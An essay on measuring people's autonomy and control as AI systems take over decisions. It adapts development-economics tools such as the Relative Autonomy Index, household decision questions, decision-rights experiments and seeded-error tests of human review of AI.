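Suppose a woman gladly lets an AI system plan her savings. She answers 1 for external motives, 1 for introjected and 4 for autonomous, and scores +9. A warehouse worker whose employer makes him follow an AI schedule answers 4, 2 and 2. His score is 6 − 2 − 8 = −4. The two would look the same in a count of who makes the decisions, since an AI system does the planning for both.

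| Respondent | External | Introjected | Autonomous | RAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladly lets an AI plan her savings | 1 | 1 | 4 | +9 |
| Has to follow an AI schedule at work | 4 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Ana, doing the books because Marek shouts | 4 | 3 | 1 | −8 |
| Answers "always true" to everything | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Answers "never true" to everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ana gets the lowest score in the table even though she is the only one of the first three who does the work herself.

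### Chad, Bangladesh and Delhi

Development economists took up the index because it matched Sen's idea of acting on what one values. *Measuring Women’s Autonomy in Chad Using the Relative Autonomy Index* (Vaz, Pratley and Alkire, 2016) used a 2012 national survey of 6,232 women and 3,365 men. EMERGE, a collection of empowerment measures at the University of California San Diego, lists 83 items for the questionnaire, in eight areas: household chores, having a job, not having a job, making large purchases, not making them, joining groups, not joining them, and feeding infants.

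The study's abstract reports that women had less autonomous motivation than men in all eight areas, but the detailed results support this for six, with the widest gaps in chores and jobs. In the other two areas, only women answered the questions on feeding infants, and women did not score lower than men on making large purchases. The people who answered about purchases were also an unusual group, about 10% of the women in the sample and 31% of the men.

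Internal consistency was acceptable or good (0.6 to 0.9) for most subscales, but below 0.6 for making purchases. Respondents also didn't separate the motives as the theory does. Their answers fell into two groups, pressured and willing, and didn't clearly distinguish fearing punishment from wanting approval.

The index overlapped little with perceived control, and this is the most important finding for choosing a measure. Among women, its correlation with satisfaction with free choice and control over life was never above 0.10. For both women and men, it did not correlate significantly in any area with the rung on which people placed themselves on a ladder of agency. A survey could therefore include both kinds of question without measuring the same thing twice.

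Vaz, Alkire and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Autonomy*, repeated the exercise with 5,500 rural households in Bangladesh, surveyed in 2011 and 2012. They covered 13 areas of life and asked one question per kind of motive in each, so they had to calculate Cronbach's alpha across areas. The values were very high, between 0.87 and 0.99, but they show only that people who felt pressured about crops, for example, also felt pressured about livestock. Among the 271 women who answered for all 13 areas, alpha for external motives was 0.993, which implies an average correlation of about 0.91 between areas. Either these women felt nearly the same external pressure in every area, or many of them chose one answer and repeated it. In Chad, where each motive had several statements, women's scores in different areas never correlated above 0.40.

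The Bangladeshi respondents also reported whether they made the decisions in each area or felt that they could if they wanted to. Their answers hardly correlated with the RAI, at 0.11 or less in every area. Acting willingly and being able to take back control of a decision seem to be almost unrelated, at least as people report them.

Prasad-Aleyamma and Dutta (2026), in *Developing an Instrument to Measure Autonomy*, adapted the index for middle-class married women in Delhi, using a 2018 survey of 600 households. They replaced some of the areas with ones that mattered locally, such as living with in-laws, needing permission to go out and joining "kitty parties" (women's savings clubs). Alphas ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, and the answers fell into three groups, as the theory predicts. When the researchers interviewed 200 of the women again, the canonical correlations between the two sets of answers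 were 0.90 to 0.99, but such correlations tend to be high because they are calculated from the best-matching combinations of answers. Better-educated women scored higher, whereas in Chad a woman's education made no difference.

### Trouble with the formula

Answers to the question about rewards are hard to interpret in more than one country. In the theory, acting for a reward is an external motive, but Chadians who agreed that they did something for a benefit often also agreed that they valued it. Vaz and colleagues dropped the statement in the areas where this happened. The Bangladesh survey combined rewards and punishments in one question, so researchers could not separate them afterwards. Women there who reported more external motives tended to report more autonomous ones too. Vaz and colleagues suggest that the women may have been working for money they wanted, or may have made social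 norms "their own". They doubt that the weighted score means the same thing for women as for men.

Anyone adapting the index to AI would immediately face this problem, because most people delegate to gain something. If the happy saver answers 4 to a question about rewards because the system earns her a better return, her score falls from +9 to +3.

The weights are open to question as well. Suppose two employees both answer 3 for autonomous motives. One uses AI because her boss demands it (external 3, introjected 1), and she scores 2. The other uses it because he is afraid of looking slow (external 1, introjected 4), and he scores 3. Vaz, Pratley and Alkire also tried a simpler formula on the data from Chad, which averages the two kinds of pressure and multiplies the result by −3. If each kind of pressure is measured with the same number of statements, she scores 3 and he scores 1.5 under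 this formula, which reverses their order. Across the whole Chadian sample, the two formulas ranked people almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.95. The choice of formula would matter more when comparing workplaces where AI is compulsory with workplaces where people merely feel they ought to use it.

Psychologists disagree about whether the motives lie on a single line. Emanuela Chemolli and Marylène Gagné tested this in 2014 and concluded that they don't, which would make any single score misleading. Kennon Sheldon and colleagues found the expected ordering in American and Russian samples in 2017, but recommended an unweighted version of the index.

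In Delhi the weights were −3, −2 and +3 on a five-point scale, so scores can range from −22 to +10. A woman who gives the middle answer to everything scores −6. Prasad-Aleyamma and Dutta read negative scores as a sign of pressure, so they would count her as controlled although she has expressed no view. The original weights add up to zero, which avoids this problem and also cancels out the effect of a habit of agreeing with every statement.

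But any single difference score loses information. In the table, the person who answers "always true" to everything and the one who answers "never true" both score 0, though the first may be both eager and under heavy pressure and the second may hardly care. The same can happen over time. If a company made its AI system compulsory and also improved it, external motives might rise by 1.5 points and autonomous ones by 1 point, and the index would not change.

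Subtracting one score from another also adds noise. If two scores have the same spread and the same reliability a, and correlate at r, the reliability of their difference is (a − r) / (1 − r). When two scores with a reliability of 0.7 are uncorrelated, their difference is just as reliable. If they correlate at 0.33, as external and autonomous motives did among Bangladeshi women running non-farm businesses, the reliability of the difference drops to 0.55. Publishing the three averages next to the index would solve most of these problems at no extra cost.

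### Versions for technology and AI

Psychologists have adapted the theory's scales to technology in general. The Center for Self-Determination Theory's *METUX Scales* has five questionnaires, on adopting a technology, its controls, the task it helps with, the wider behaviour it supports, and life as a whole. Separate questionnaires are useful because someone can enjoy operating a scheduling assistant but hate the working day it plans. Burnell, Peters and colleagues refined and validated four of the five in two experiments with 1,521 participants, reported in *Technology evaluations are associated with psychological need satisfaction*. *Development and Validation of a Basic Psychological Needs Scale for Technology Use* offers a separate scale, tested on four samples totalling 821 people.

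Tests of versions for AI have involved far fewer people. In *Applying and validating the METUX model in Chinese higher education*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave AI versions of all five questionnaires to 320 Chinese students. Three worked acceptably. The other two, on controls and tasks, did poorly, particularly where they mixed positive and negative statements. They improved when the researchers made every statement positive and tried them on another 189 students. Some of that improvement may not be real, because people who agree with everything look consistent when all the statements point the same way.

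The adoption questionnaire, one of the three that worked, comes closest to an RAI for AI because it covers people's motives for using a technology, including pressure from others. But it covers their motives only when they start using it. Someone who gladly adopted an AI system may still be using it years later only because her employer has stopped supporting anything else.

Many studies of AI use the theory without a validated scale. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) adapted questionnaires about teachers by replacing "instructor" with "tutor" and dropping statements that no longer fit. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), on AI interviewers, used new questions. These choices are reasonable for comparing two designs in one experiment, but they don't provide a baseline for tracking change from year to year.

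Studies of how AI affects students' autonomy have reported conflicting results that are hard to interpret. In *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026), engineering students reported moderate gains in autonomy from chatbots. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students described work they had handed to AI as empty and hollow. The researchers inferred from these focus groups that the students had lost autonomy and competence, but they did not measure motivation with a validated instrument. The two groups of students may have had different experiences, or the researchers may have asked them about different things.

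Newer scales for AI dependence have a more basic problem, which is that they can miss what users mean by dependence. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 considered themselves dependent, but on average they disagreed with the statements on existing dependence scales, which draw heavily on addiction research. They used "dependence" to mean constant use, saving effort and handing over their thinking, including decisions about work and health.

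One of them turned to chatbots too quickly despite knowing it would probably be better to work unaided. The RAI has no category for habit, which is neither pressure nor endorsement. Nobody is pressuring this person, who may not feel guilty either, so the answers might be 1, 1 and 2, for a mildly autonomous score of +3. Much everyday delegation to AI is probably habit.

### Willing, pressured or persuaded

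Even so, the RAI can help distinguish willing delegation to AI from delegation under pressure, which scales of perceived control can't do. If delegation doubled in five years while scores stayed high, people would mostly be handing over decisions because they wanted to, whereas falling scores would mean that pressure played a larger part. This is useful for testing the claim that competition drives gradual disempowerment. The theory counts being forced by circumstances as an external motive, so managers who adopt AI only to avoid losing customers should score low. The existing statements, about getting into trouble or pleasing others, would need rewriting for these managers. Vaz and colleagues already suggest separating economic pressure from social pressure.

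A score of +9 shows that somebody endorses her reasons, whatever their source. The saver's AI system might spend a year telling her that a large pension matters more than helping her brother. If she comes to believe it and feels no pressure, she will answer 1, 1 and 4, exactly as she would have if she had always thought so. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes something similar in people who discuss moral and spiritual questions with chatbots and feel that they are exploring freely, while the chatbot constrains the conditions in which they do it. Researchers can look for such distortion of values in the conversations, but they cannot detect it with a questionnaire about motives.

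The problem is older than AI, and development economists call it adaptive preference when people come to want only what they can get. In Delhi, Ankita Gupta told Prasad-Aleyamma and Dutta that she doesn't need permission for anything because she does nothing that makes her husband uncomfortable, so she could honestly report no pressure. Some of the women who complained most of frustration had chosen their own husbands or decided when to have children. Prasad-Aleyamma and Dutta ask whether a woman can attain autonomy without first feeling the lack of it. If she can't, scores might fall at first when people learn how an AI system has been steering them, even though they would be better able to resist it.

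Willingness also does not show whether a group still controls anything. In the housing panel's third year, the three members who rely on the AI system and the two who still read the files may all be doing what they want, so all five could score +9.

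## Asking who makes the decisions

Feeling in control and acting willingly are states of mind, so nobody else can check a respondent's answers about them. Questions about who makes decisions are closer to factual. If a woman reports that she chose the family's new refrigerator, an interviewer can ask her husband whether she did. Survey researchers have asked who makes household decisions since at least the 1990s, mostly to measure how much power married women have at home. Testing has found many flaws in these questions, and most of the flaws would also affect questions about AI.

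### The household questions

The biggest source of answers is the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme that collects national data on population and health in 90 countries. Chhabra and Hurtado (2020), in *Measurement Brief*, quote the 2016 Uganda survey, in which interviewers asked women, "Who usually makes decisions about health care for yourself". A woman could name herself, her husband or partner, both jointly, or someone else. Interviewers then asked the same question about major household purchases and visits to her family.

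The wording varies by country. In Peru in 2014, interviewers asked who "has the last say", which is slightly different from asking who usually decides, since a wife may usually choose the furniture but lose whenever her husband objects. Researchers most often count a woman as having a say if she decides alone or jointly.

*Agency and Empowerment* (Ibrahim and Alkire, 2007) includes household decisions in a shortlist of indicators that can be compared between countries. The other indicators are control over personal decisions, autonomy in particular areas of life (measured by the Relative Autonomy Index), and the ability to change things in one's own life and community. The paper reuses questions from earlier surveys where possible. Only the item on changing one's community comes close to measuring collective agency.

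*Measuring Women's Agency* (Donald, Koolwal and colleagues, 2017) instead divides agency into three steps, in which a person sets a goal, feels able to pursue it, and acts on it. Questions about household decisions measure the last step, and scales of perceived control measure the middle one. The published version (2020) criticises earlier frameworks as "disorganized and partial". Goal-setting is easy to overlook with AI. If someone asks a chatbot what career to aim for and then makes every decision along the way herself, she will get full marks for acting on her goals, even though she may not have set them.

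### Couples who disagree

Goldstein, in *Decision making measures*, compared husbands' and wives' answers about who decides on major purchases, and found that 47% of couples disagreed. Both named the husband in 27.6% of couples, both answered "jointly" in 24.3%, and both named the wife in 1.4%. The 53% who agreed are less impressive than they look, because some couples would agree by luck. If husbands and wives had answered independently, with the same overall share for each answer, 42% would still have agreed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

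kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.53 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.2, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Agreement also depends heavily on the type of decision. In *Understanding the Measurement of Women's Autonomy*, Seymour and Peterman (2017) studied couples in rural Bangladesh and northern Ghana. The share of couples who gave matching accounts of how they made a decision ranged from 5% to 42% in Bangladesh and from 9% to 75% in Ghana. Agreement about daily tasks in Bangladesh was among the lowest, at 5%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that many of these couples disagreed about who held power. 84% of men and 74% of women said they decided alone, possibly because each was thinking of their own tasks. It is harder to explain why about 48% of Bangladeshi women described decisions about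 farm production as joint when only 20% of men did.

Disagreement between spouses can be informative. In Goldstein's analysis, wives who earned more than their husbands or owned land were more likely to claim a bigger role in decisions than their husbands said they had, but no more likely to have a role that both spouses acknowledged. Perhaps couples disagree most where power is shifting. But the wives also supplied the information on earnings and land, so some women may describe themselves as more powerful whatever they are asked.

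### How scoring changes the ranking

In the survey described on EMERGE's *Women's Decision Making-Ecuador* page, interviewers first ask who usually has the final say on a decision. They then ask whether the couple has disagreed about this kind of decision in the past six months and whose opinion prevailed, or whose would have prevailed if they had disagreed. Finally, they ask who would decide in an ideal situation. Researchers can count the decisions a woman makes alone, those she makes alone or jointly, those where her opinion prevails after a disagreement, or those where the actual decision maker is also her ideal one.

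Counting joint decisions can change who ranks higher. Suppose Rosa decides five of nine matters alone and her husband decides the other four, while Elena decides one alone and shares the other eight. Rosa leads 5 to 1 if only sole decisions count, but Elena leads 9 to 5 if joint decisions count too.

Peterman, Schwab and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring women's decisionmaking*, tested such choices on data from cash and food programmes in Ecuador, Uganda and Yemen. They found that small changes in the indicator altered both how women ranked and whether a programme appeared to have worked. In Ecuador, correlations between the different scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.65, according to Peterman (2015), in *Challenges to measuring women's decision making power*. In Uganda, according to an earlier World Bank blog post, cash transfers raised the number of decisions women made alone or jointly by about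 half a decision. They had no significant effect on the number women made alone, so a researcher who counted only those decisions would have concluded that the money made no difference.

In Uganda, the team also varied how interviewers introduced the questions. Some women first heard that many Ugandan women have control over such matters, others heard a negative introduction, and a third group heard neither. The World Bank post reports no significant effect, but the 2021 article concludes that answers are open to social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that looks best, and calls for more research. Peterman and colleagues recommend against judging a programme's effect on empowerment by the standard questions alone.

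### Deciding alone and feeling free

Seymour and Peterman (2018), in *Context and measurement*, used the Relative Autonomy Index to test whether people who decided alone felt the most autonomous. They found that the relationship depended on the country, the person's sex and the kind of decision. This matters for researchers who count only sole decisions, because they assume that deciding alone is the most empowering arrangement.

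In their 2017 version, women in Bangladesh who made farm decisions jointly tended to have more autonomy than those who made them alone. For personal matters such as religion and daily tasks, those who decided jointly tended to have less. Among women in Ghana, neither arrangement predicted autonomy in farming. Even with age, education, wealth and several other factors included, the models explained only 2% to 7% of the differences in autonomy. Some of this weakness may come from problems with the index itself. Barely 2% of the Bangladeshi women decided alone about crops, so it is also hard to tell what deciding alone means to them.

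In *Developing and testing measures of reproductive decision-making agency in Nepal*, Hinson, Edmeades and colleagues (2019) explain why both answers are ambiguous. A woman may decide about contraception alone because she is powerful, or because she has to hide it from her husband. "Jointly" may describe equal partners or a wife whose husband barely consults her. They therefore asked 1,000 married women four things about each decision: whether they had shared their opinion, whether they felt others had considered it, who made the final decision, and whether they were satisfied with the process. A woman who kept quiet because she didn't care about the issue or already agreed with her husband could still count as having high agency if she took part in the final decision and was satisfied with the process. The resulting measure correlated at only 0.43 with one based on the usual single question.

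Leaving a decision to someone else can be a sign of power. Chhabra and Hurtado cite research suggesting that the spouse with more bargaining power may be the one who can leave decisions to the other. Similarly, an executive who has an AI assistant sort her email is no less powerful than a clerk who sorts his own.

### Questions about what people could do

In *Is It Time to Rethink How We Measure Women's Household Decision-Making Power*, Glennerster and Walsh (2017) compared the standard question with more concrete ones in Bangladesh. Only 16% of women reported that they usually made decisions about their own health care, alone or jointly. Of that 16%, nearly a quarter could not take a sick child to the doctor until their husbands came home. Among the other 84%, more than half could take the child on their own.

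Out of 1,000 women, then, about 120 had a say by the standard question and could also take the child to the doctor, while at least 420 could take the child but had no say. The standard question would have missed more than three quarters of the women who could act. (One question is about the woman's health and the other about her child's, so some mismatch is reasonable, but women who appeared to have no say could often buy medicine for themselves too.)

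In *Using machine learning and qualitative interviews to design a five-question survey module*, Jayachandran, Biradavolu and Cooper (2023) developed a systematic way to choose between questions, working with 209 married women in rural Haryana, in northern India.

1. Trained interviewers talked to each woman privately for about 45 minutes, while a colleague kept the rest of the family busy in another room.
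2. The interviewers scored each transcript from 1 to 4 in six areas of life, such as spending, fertility and freedom to leave the house, and averaged the scores.
3. Each woman also answered 63 survey questions, most of them from existing questionnaires.
4. A computer ran LASSO, a form of regression that discards weak predictors, 1,000 times to see which answers predicted the interview scores. Each run used a random half of the women.
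5. The researchers kept the five questions that LASSO selected most often.

The five questions are whether others hear the woman's opinion when the household buys something expensive like a bicycle or a cow, whether she needs permission to buy clothes for herself, whether she may buy things in the market without asking her partner, whether she may visit women in other neighbourhoods, and whom she consults about her children's health care. The average of these five had a correlation of 0.54 with the interview scores, compared with 0.46 for the average of all 63 questions and typically only 0.25 for five questions picked at random.

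Three of the five questions are about what a woman is allowed to do. None is about who usually decides, and none has her rate her power in general. This result may partly reflect how the interviewers scored freedom of movement, since those scores also depended on whether a woman needed permission. The researchers used the same 209 women to choose the questions and to calculate the correlation, so the correlation would probably be somewhat weaker in another sample.

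They had hoped to use a game with real money as a second benchmark. Women chose between 300 rupees for themselves and various sums for their husbands, on the theory that a woman with little say over her husband's money would give up more to get her own. But some of the women with the least agency always chose the money for their husbands, because they thought of money as men's business or feared their husbands' anger. People with little control don't necessarily ask for more, so users who tell a survey they are content to let AI decide may still have little control.

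### A draft module for AI

The household questions can be adapted to AI fairly directly. An interviewer would name a kind of decision, such as choosing a medical treatment, making a large purchase or planning a week's work, and ask about the last time it came up. Asking about the last time is better than asking what "usually" happens, because respondents then have a definite event in mind. The answer options could be:

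- I decided without AI.
- AI suggested and I chose.
- AI decided and I could have changed it.
- AI decided and I could not have changed it.
- Another person or an organisation decided.
- I don't know who or what decided.
- There was no such decision.

Follow-up questions would go to everyone who took part in the decision or let AI make it, whichever option they picked.

| Follow-up question | Household model | What it helps to distinguish |
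|---|---|---|
| Did you consider anything the AI had not suggested? | Hinson and colleagues, on whether a woman shared her opinion | Choosing from approving |
| When you last disagreed with the AI, what happened? If you never have, what would happen? | EMERGE, on disagreements | Real influence from nominal influence |
| Could you have decided otherwise, and what would it have cost you? | Glennerster and Walsh, on what a woman could do | Welcome help from being stuck |
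| Could you make this decision without AI next month? | Glennerster and Walsh, on acting without the husband | Revocable from irrevocable delegation |
| Ideally, who or what would decide? | EMERGE, on the ideal decision maker | Wanted from unwanted delegation |
| How much would a bad decision have mattered? | Chhabra and Hurtado, on weighting decisions | Important from trivial decisions |

These questions are untested. Researchers could choose between them by adapting the method of Jayachandran and colleagues. They would interview a couple of hundred people about their use of AI, perhaps with their chat histories open, and keep the questions whose answers best predict the interview findings. The best set would probably differ between, say, nurses and small investors.

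The answer "AI suggested and I chose" is the new version of "jointly" and will probably be just as common and vague. It covers someone who asks for three treatment options, reads up on them and picks a fourth, as well as someone who accepts the first suggestion without reading it. Chhabra and Hurtado mention a similar pattern in households, where men are more likely to propose some ideas and women to accept or reject them. Whoever makes the proposal has already ruled out the other options before the other person responds.

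All five members of the housing panel would choose this option in the first, third and fifth years. The three members who stopped reading the files would answer differently in the first and third years if asked when they last voted against a recommendation, and why. Asking whether the panel could work without the system next month would bring different answers in the third and fifth years.

**Trivial and important decisions.** Counting decisions gives buying a bag of rice the same weight as buying a cow. The World Bank post reports that 74% of women in Ecuador made decisions about their own health alone, but only 34% decided alone about large assets. AI would make the imbalance much worse, because someone may let it make dozens of small choices a day, about routes, playlists and the order of messages, and one decision a year about a mortgage. A survey that counted decisions would give the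 mortgage almost no weight.

Small decisions are informative when people need permission to make them. In Haryana, one of the best questions was about buying clothes. A woman who needs permission to buy a shirt probably lacks control over larger things too, whereas letting an AI system choose one's clothes doesn't imply this. A survey should therefore include small decisions where an employer or a company doesn't let people overrule the AI, and can safely leave out most others.

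Spouses in Bangladesh sometimes disagreed about whether their household had made a particular kind of decision. Only 57% of couples agreed on whether they had made decisions about protection from violence. Researchers usually treat "no such decision" as not applicable and leave it out of the percentages. This is reasonable if the decision didn't arise, but misleading if the respondent didn't notice it.

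Suppose a tenant knows of ten decisions about her home. She makes five and her landlord makes five, so her score is 50%. An AI system then takes over two of hers and three of his without her noticing. She now makes three of the five decisions she still knows of, so her score rises to 60% even though she has lost control of two.

The problem is already large in health care, where Pew found that many Americans don't know whether AI has played any part. Researchers should therefore report "I don't know who or what decided" as a separate answer, and treat a rise in the share choosing it as a warning sign. But people can't choose it for a decision they have never heard of, so researchers would also have to ask hospitals, landlords and employers which decisions they leave to AI, much as they interview husbands as well as wives.

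Social desirability could also distort the answers. A doctor whose hospital promises human oversight has good reason to report that she made the decision herself, and a student may not want to admit that a chatbot decided for him. In an office where everyone is supposed to be enthusiastic about AI, workers might instead overstate how much AI decides.

### "Could you have decided otherwise?"

The headline question measures how much people have delegated, not whether they have lost control. Priya lets an AI system choose her electricity tariff and could switch back in five minutes. Tom, a warehouse supervisor, approves an AI system's shift plan every week. He can change it but would have to justify each change in writing, and his manager treats frequent changes as a sign of poor performance. Priya would answer that AI decided and Tom would answer that he did, so Tom appears to have more control.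 On the follow-up question, Priya appears to have more. Alkire makes a similar criticism of development surveys, which tend to measure control rather than effective freedom.

People may be allowed to overrule an AI system but find it hard to do, so the draft also asks how hard it would have been. A patient who could have refused an AI-chosen treatment only by waiting eight months for another clinic should not get the same score as one who could have asked her doctor for something else.

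For groups, the question must also cover the result. In the housing panel's third year, the two members who still read every file would truthfully answer that they could have voted otherwise. It would be better to ask them whether the applicant would then have got a different answer. An interviewer could also ask all five members whether the panel could reject a bad recommendation if most of them wanted to. They might disagree, as spouses do, and this would be worth reporting because an average would hide it.

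Glennerster and Walsh point out that the general headline question is still useful because researchers can compare answers across many countries and years, whereas concrete questions go out of date or make sense only in one place. Asking whether someone could buy headache pills is informative in rural Bangladesh but not in the United States. Questions about AI will go out of date even faster, so a survey meant to run for decades would need both a fixed headline question and follow-ups that researchers revise.

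Answers about what a person could do are opinions, and someone who has never tried to overrule an AI system may be wrong about what would happen. The household questionnaire for Ecuador addresses this by asking about a real disagreement first, and about an imaginary one only if there hasn't been any. Researchers could report the two kinds of answer separately. If the share of people who had disagreed with the AI kept shrinking, even a steady share answering "yes, I could have" would be based on less and less experience.

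## Testing control through behaviour

Researchers can offer people money to give up a decision, plant a mistake for them to catch, or switch an AI system off to see how they cope, instead of asking them what they could do without it. These tests cost far more than a survey question, so they suit a few hundred people or a single institution better than a whole country.

### What people pay to keep a decision

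A manager may keep a decision because she likes deciding, or because she expects to decide better than anyone else. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) separated these motives with a two-part experiment.

In the first part, one player (the principal) chooses a risky project and how much effort to put into it. Effort is costly, and each unit adds one percentage point to the chance of success. She can instead leave both choices to a second player, and she states the minimum effort he must make for her to do so. At that minimum, keeping the decision and handing it over are worth the same to her.

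In the second part, she sees two lotteries with the same payoffs and odds as those two options, though nobody tells her where they come from. For each one, she names the smallest certain payment she would accept instead. Neither lottery gives her anything to decide, so if she puts a higher price on the one that matches handing over, the difference is what she was giving up to stay in charge:

value of deciding = price of the delegation lottery − price of the control lottery

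In an example from *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020), a principal's choices produce two lotteries. The control lottery gives her a 50% chance of 195 points and a 50% chance of 75, while the delegation lottery gives her a 40% chance of 190 points and a 60% chance of 100. If she would accept 140 points in place of the control lottery and 160 in place of the delegation lottery, deciding for herself is worth 20 points to her.

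Bartling and colleagues' Swiss participants valued making the decision themselves at 27 points on average. When Ferreira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 274 principals in France and Japan, the averages in different versions ranged from 19 to 42 points, and participants valued the delegation lotteries 13% to 25% more than the control lotteries. In one version, a computer program replaced the second player. French participants gave up about 37 points to keep the decision from the program and about 41 to keep it from a person, while Japanese participants gave up about 41 points with the program and 19 with a person. Participants therefore valued control even when there was no other person to be free of or to have power over.

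The program chose its effort at random, so it was a poor substitute for an AI system that might be better than the principal. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) came closer with two paid experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Participants delegated too little to both an AI and a human agent, even after learning that the agents performed better. But they were more willing to delegate to the AI, which suggests that they disliked giving up the decision more than they distrusted machines. In *Choose Your Agent*'s negotiation experiment (2026), people who preferred an AI adviser to an AI that negotiated for them mostly wanted to keep "full control", even though taking advice was more work.

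The design of *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) is especially useful for measuring revocability. Some participants could adopt a pricing algorithm and override it at any time, while others could adopt it only by giving it every pricing decision for several rounds. The difference in uptake between two such groups shows how much people value being able to change their minds.

In households, it can be a bad sign when someone will give up a lot of money for control. Almås, Armand and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Changing Control*, gave women from poor households in Macedonia a choice between money for themselves and a larger sum for their husbands. A woman might start with a choice of 550 denars (about $10) for herself or 600 for him. If she kept choosing her own money, her offer fell to 138 denars and then to 35, while his stayed at 600. If she switched, the computer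 adjusted the offers to find the amount at which she no longer cared who was paid. One of her choices was then paid out. The stakes were between 42% and 84% of a household's average daily spending. She made her choices in an office with only a female assistant present.

As in the Haryana game, the theory is that a woman gives up more to receive money herself if she has little say over her husband's money. A government programme made it possible to test this because it paid a school benefit to mothers in some randomly chosen municipalities and to household heads, usually men, in the others. Almås and colleagues estimate that, among the 768 women, those in municipalities that paid household heads gave up 21.7% of the sum on average, compared with 15.5% where mothers were paid. So women gave up less to control the money where they were likely to have more control already.

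The measure doesn't work equally well everywhere. *Experimental measures of intra-household resource control* (Ambler, Jones and Recalde, 2024) reports on a similar game played by 3,387 couples in Ghana and Uganda. The results matched survey measures of women's agency in Uganda but not in Ghana. Some women would even give up money to have the payment go to their husbands, and these women tended to be better off and more empowered. In Haryana, however, some of the women who chose money for their husbands had the least agency, so a woman can be willing to pay little for control either because she feels secure or because she is afraid.

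The same problem would arise with AI. If workers demand less money each year to let an AI system plan their shifts, they may have come to trust it, or they may have stopped believing that anyone would follow plans they made themselves. A high price is ambiguous too, because people may enjoy the activity. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) calls this the "experiential value" of taking part. Someone might pay to keep cooking her own dinner because she enjoys it, without feeling that AI threatens her control over anything.

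The price at which one person would sell her vote also doesn't measure a group's control. In the housing panel's third year, three of the five members always vote with the AI system, so a fourth member has no control over the outcome and would lose nothing by selling her vote. If she sold it for very little, a researcher might wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about control.

### The sense of agency in milliseconds

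Psychologists can also measure the feeling of control without asking about it. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and colleagues had people watch a fast clock hand and press a key, which produced a tone a quarter of a second later. Participants reported where the hand was at the press or at the tone. When they pressed the key deliberately, they placed the press about 15 milliseconds too late and the tone about 46 milliseconds too early, so the two seemed closer together than they were. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart than they were. Researchers call the apparent shortening after a deliberate press intentional binding, and use it as an indirect measure of the sense of agency.

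Bruno Berberian and colleagues found in 2012 that the effect shrank as a flight simulator took over more of a task. But it isn't a practical measure for populations, because detecting a shift of a few hundredths of a second takes special equipment and many repetitions. Marc Buehner also found in 2012 that people perceive some binding even when a machine presses the key. A larger problem is that the effect concerns actions with almost immediate results. A panel member votes on a flat weeks before anyone moves in, and when an assistant negotiates a refund overnight, its owner doesn't press a key that could be timed.

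### Whether human review is real

Many institutions promise that a person reviews their AI systems' decisions, but often the only evidence of review is a click. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a hiring manager who clicks to reject a job applicant because of a low automated score. The click alone does not make the manager's involvement meaningful. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

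The easiest measure to count is the override rate, the share of the system's recommendations that reviewers reject. ICO's *Human review* suggests logging every override and the reviewer's reasons for it. In 2019, the ICO advised flagging reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have assessed the case, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). But a low override rate is hard to interpret, because reviewers of an excellent system should nearly always agree with it.

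A seeded-error test removes some of this ambiguity by slipping known mistakes into the stream that reviewers approve. Airports have long done this by projecting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage. For an AI system, the test could work as follows:

1. Collect mistakes the system has actually made and write others like them, including some that would do serious harm.
2. Slip them into the normal stream at random, with nothing to distinguish them.
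3. Let the review run to its usual end, so that the test covers the final decision as well as each reviewer's click.
4. Stop any mistake that gets through before it affects anyone.
5. Count how many of the planted mistakes reviewers rejected, which gives the catch rate, and how many sound recommendations they rejected.

The override rate depends on the catch rate c, on the share f of sound recommendations that reviewers wrongly reject, and on the share e of the system's recommendations that are mistaken:

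override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Suppose 2% of recommendations are mistaken. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of the mistakes and wrongly rejects 1% of the sound recommendations has an override rate of 1.8% + 0.98%, or about 2.8%. A reviewer who rejects 2.8% of recommendations at random, without reading them, has the same override rate but catches only 2.8% of the mistakes.

| Override rate | Catch rate | Likely explanation |
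|---|---|---|
| Low | High | A good system with attentive reviewers |
| Low | Low | Reviewers approve almost everything |
| High | High | A poor system, with reviewers making up for it |
| High | Low | Reviewers often intervene, but in the wrong cases |

Planting more mistakes measures the catch rate more precisely but can change how reviewers behave. If reviewers catch 16 out of 20 planted mistakes, the catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A test with a mistake in every tenth file would therefore probably overstate the share of rare mistakes the same reviewers catch in an ordinary week. It is better to plant a few each month and add up the results over a year.

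Shaw and Nave in effect ran a large seeded-error test in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Across three preregistered experiments, 1,372 people answered puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, and could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and confidently wrong on others. Participants consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. According to a blogger's summary, maroffo's *From cognitive load to cognitive surrender* (2026), their accuracy rose about 25 percentage points above the baseline when the chatbot was right and fell about 15 points below the baseline when it was wrong.

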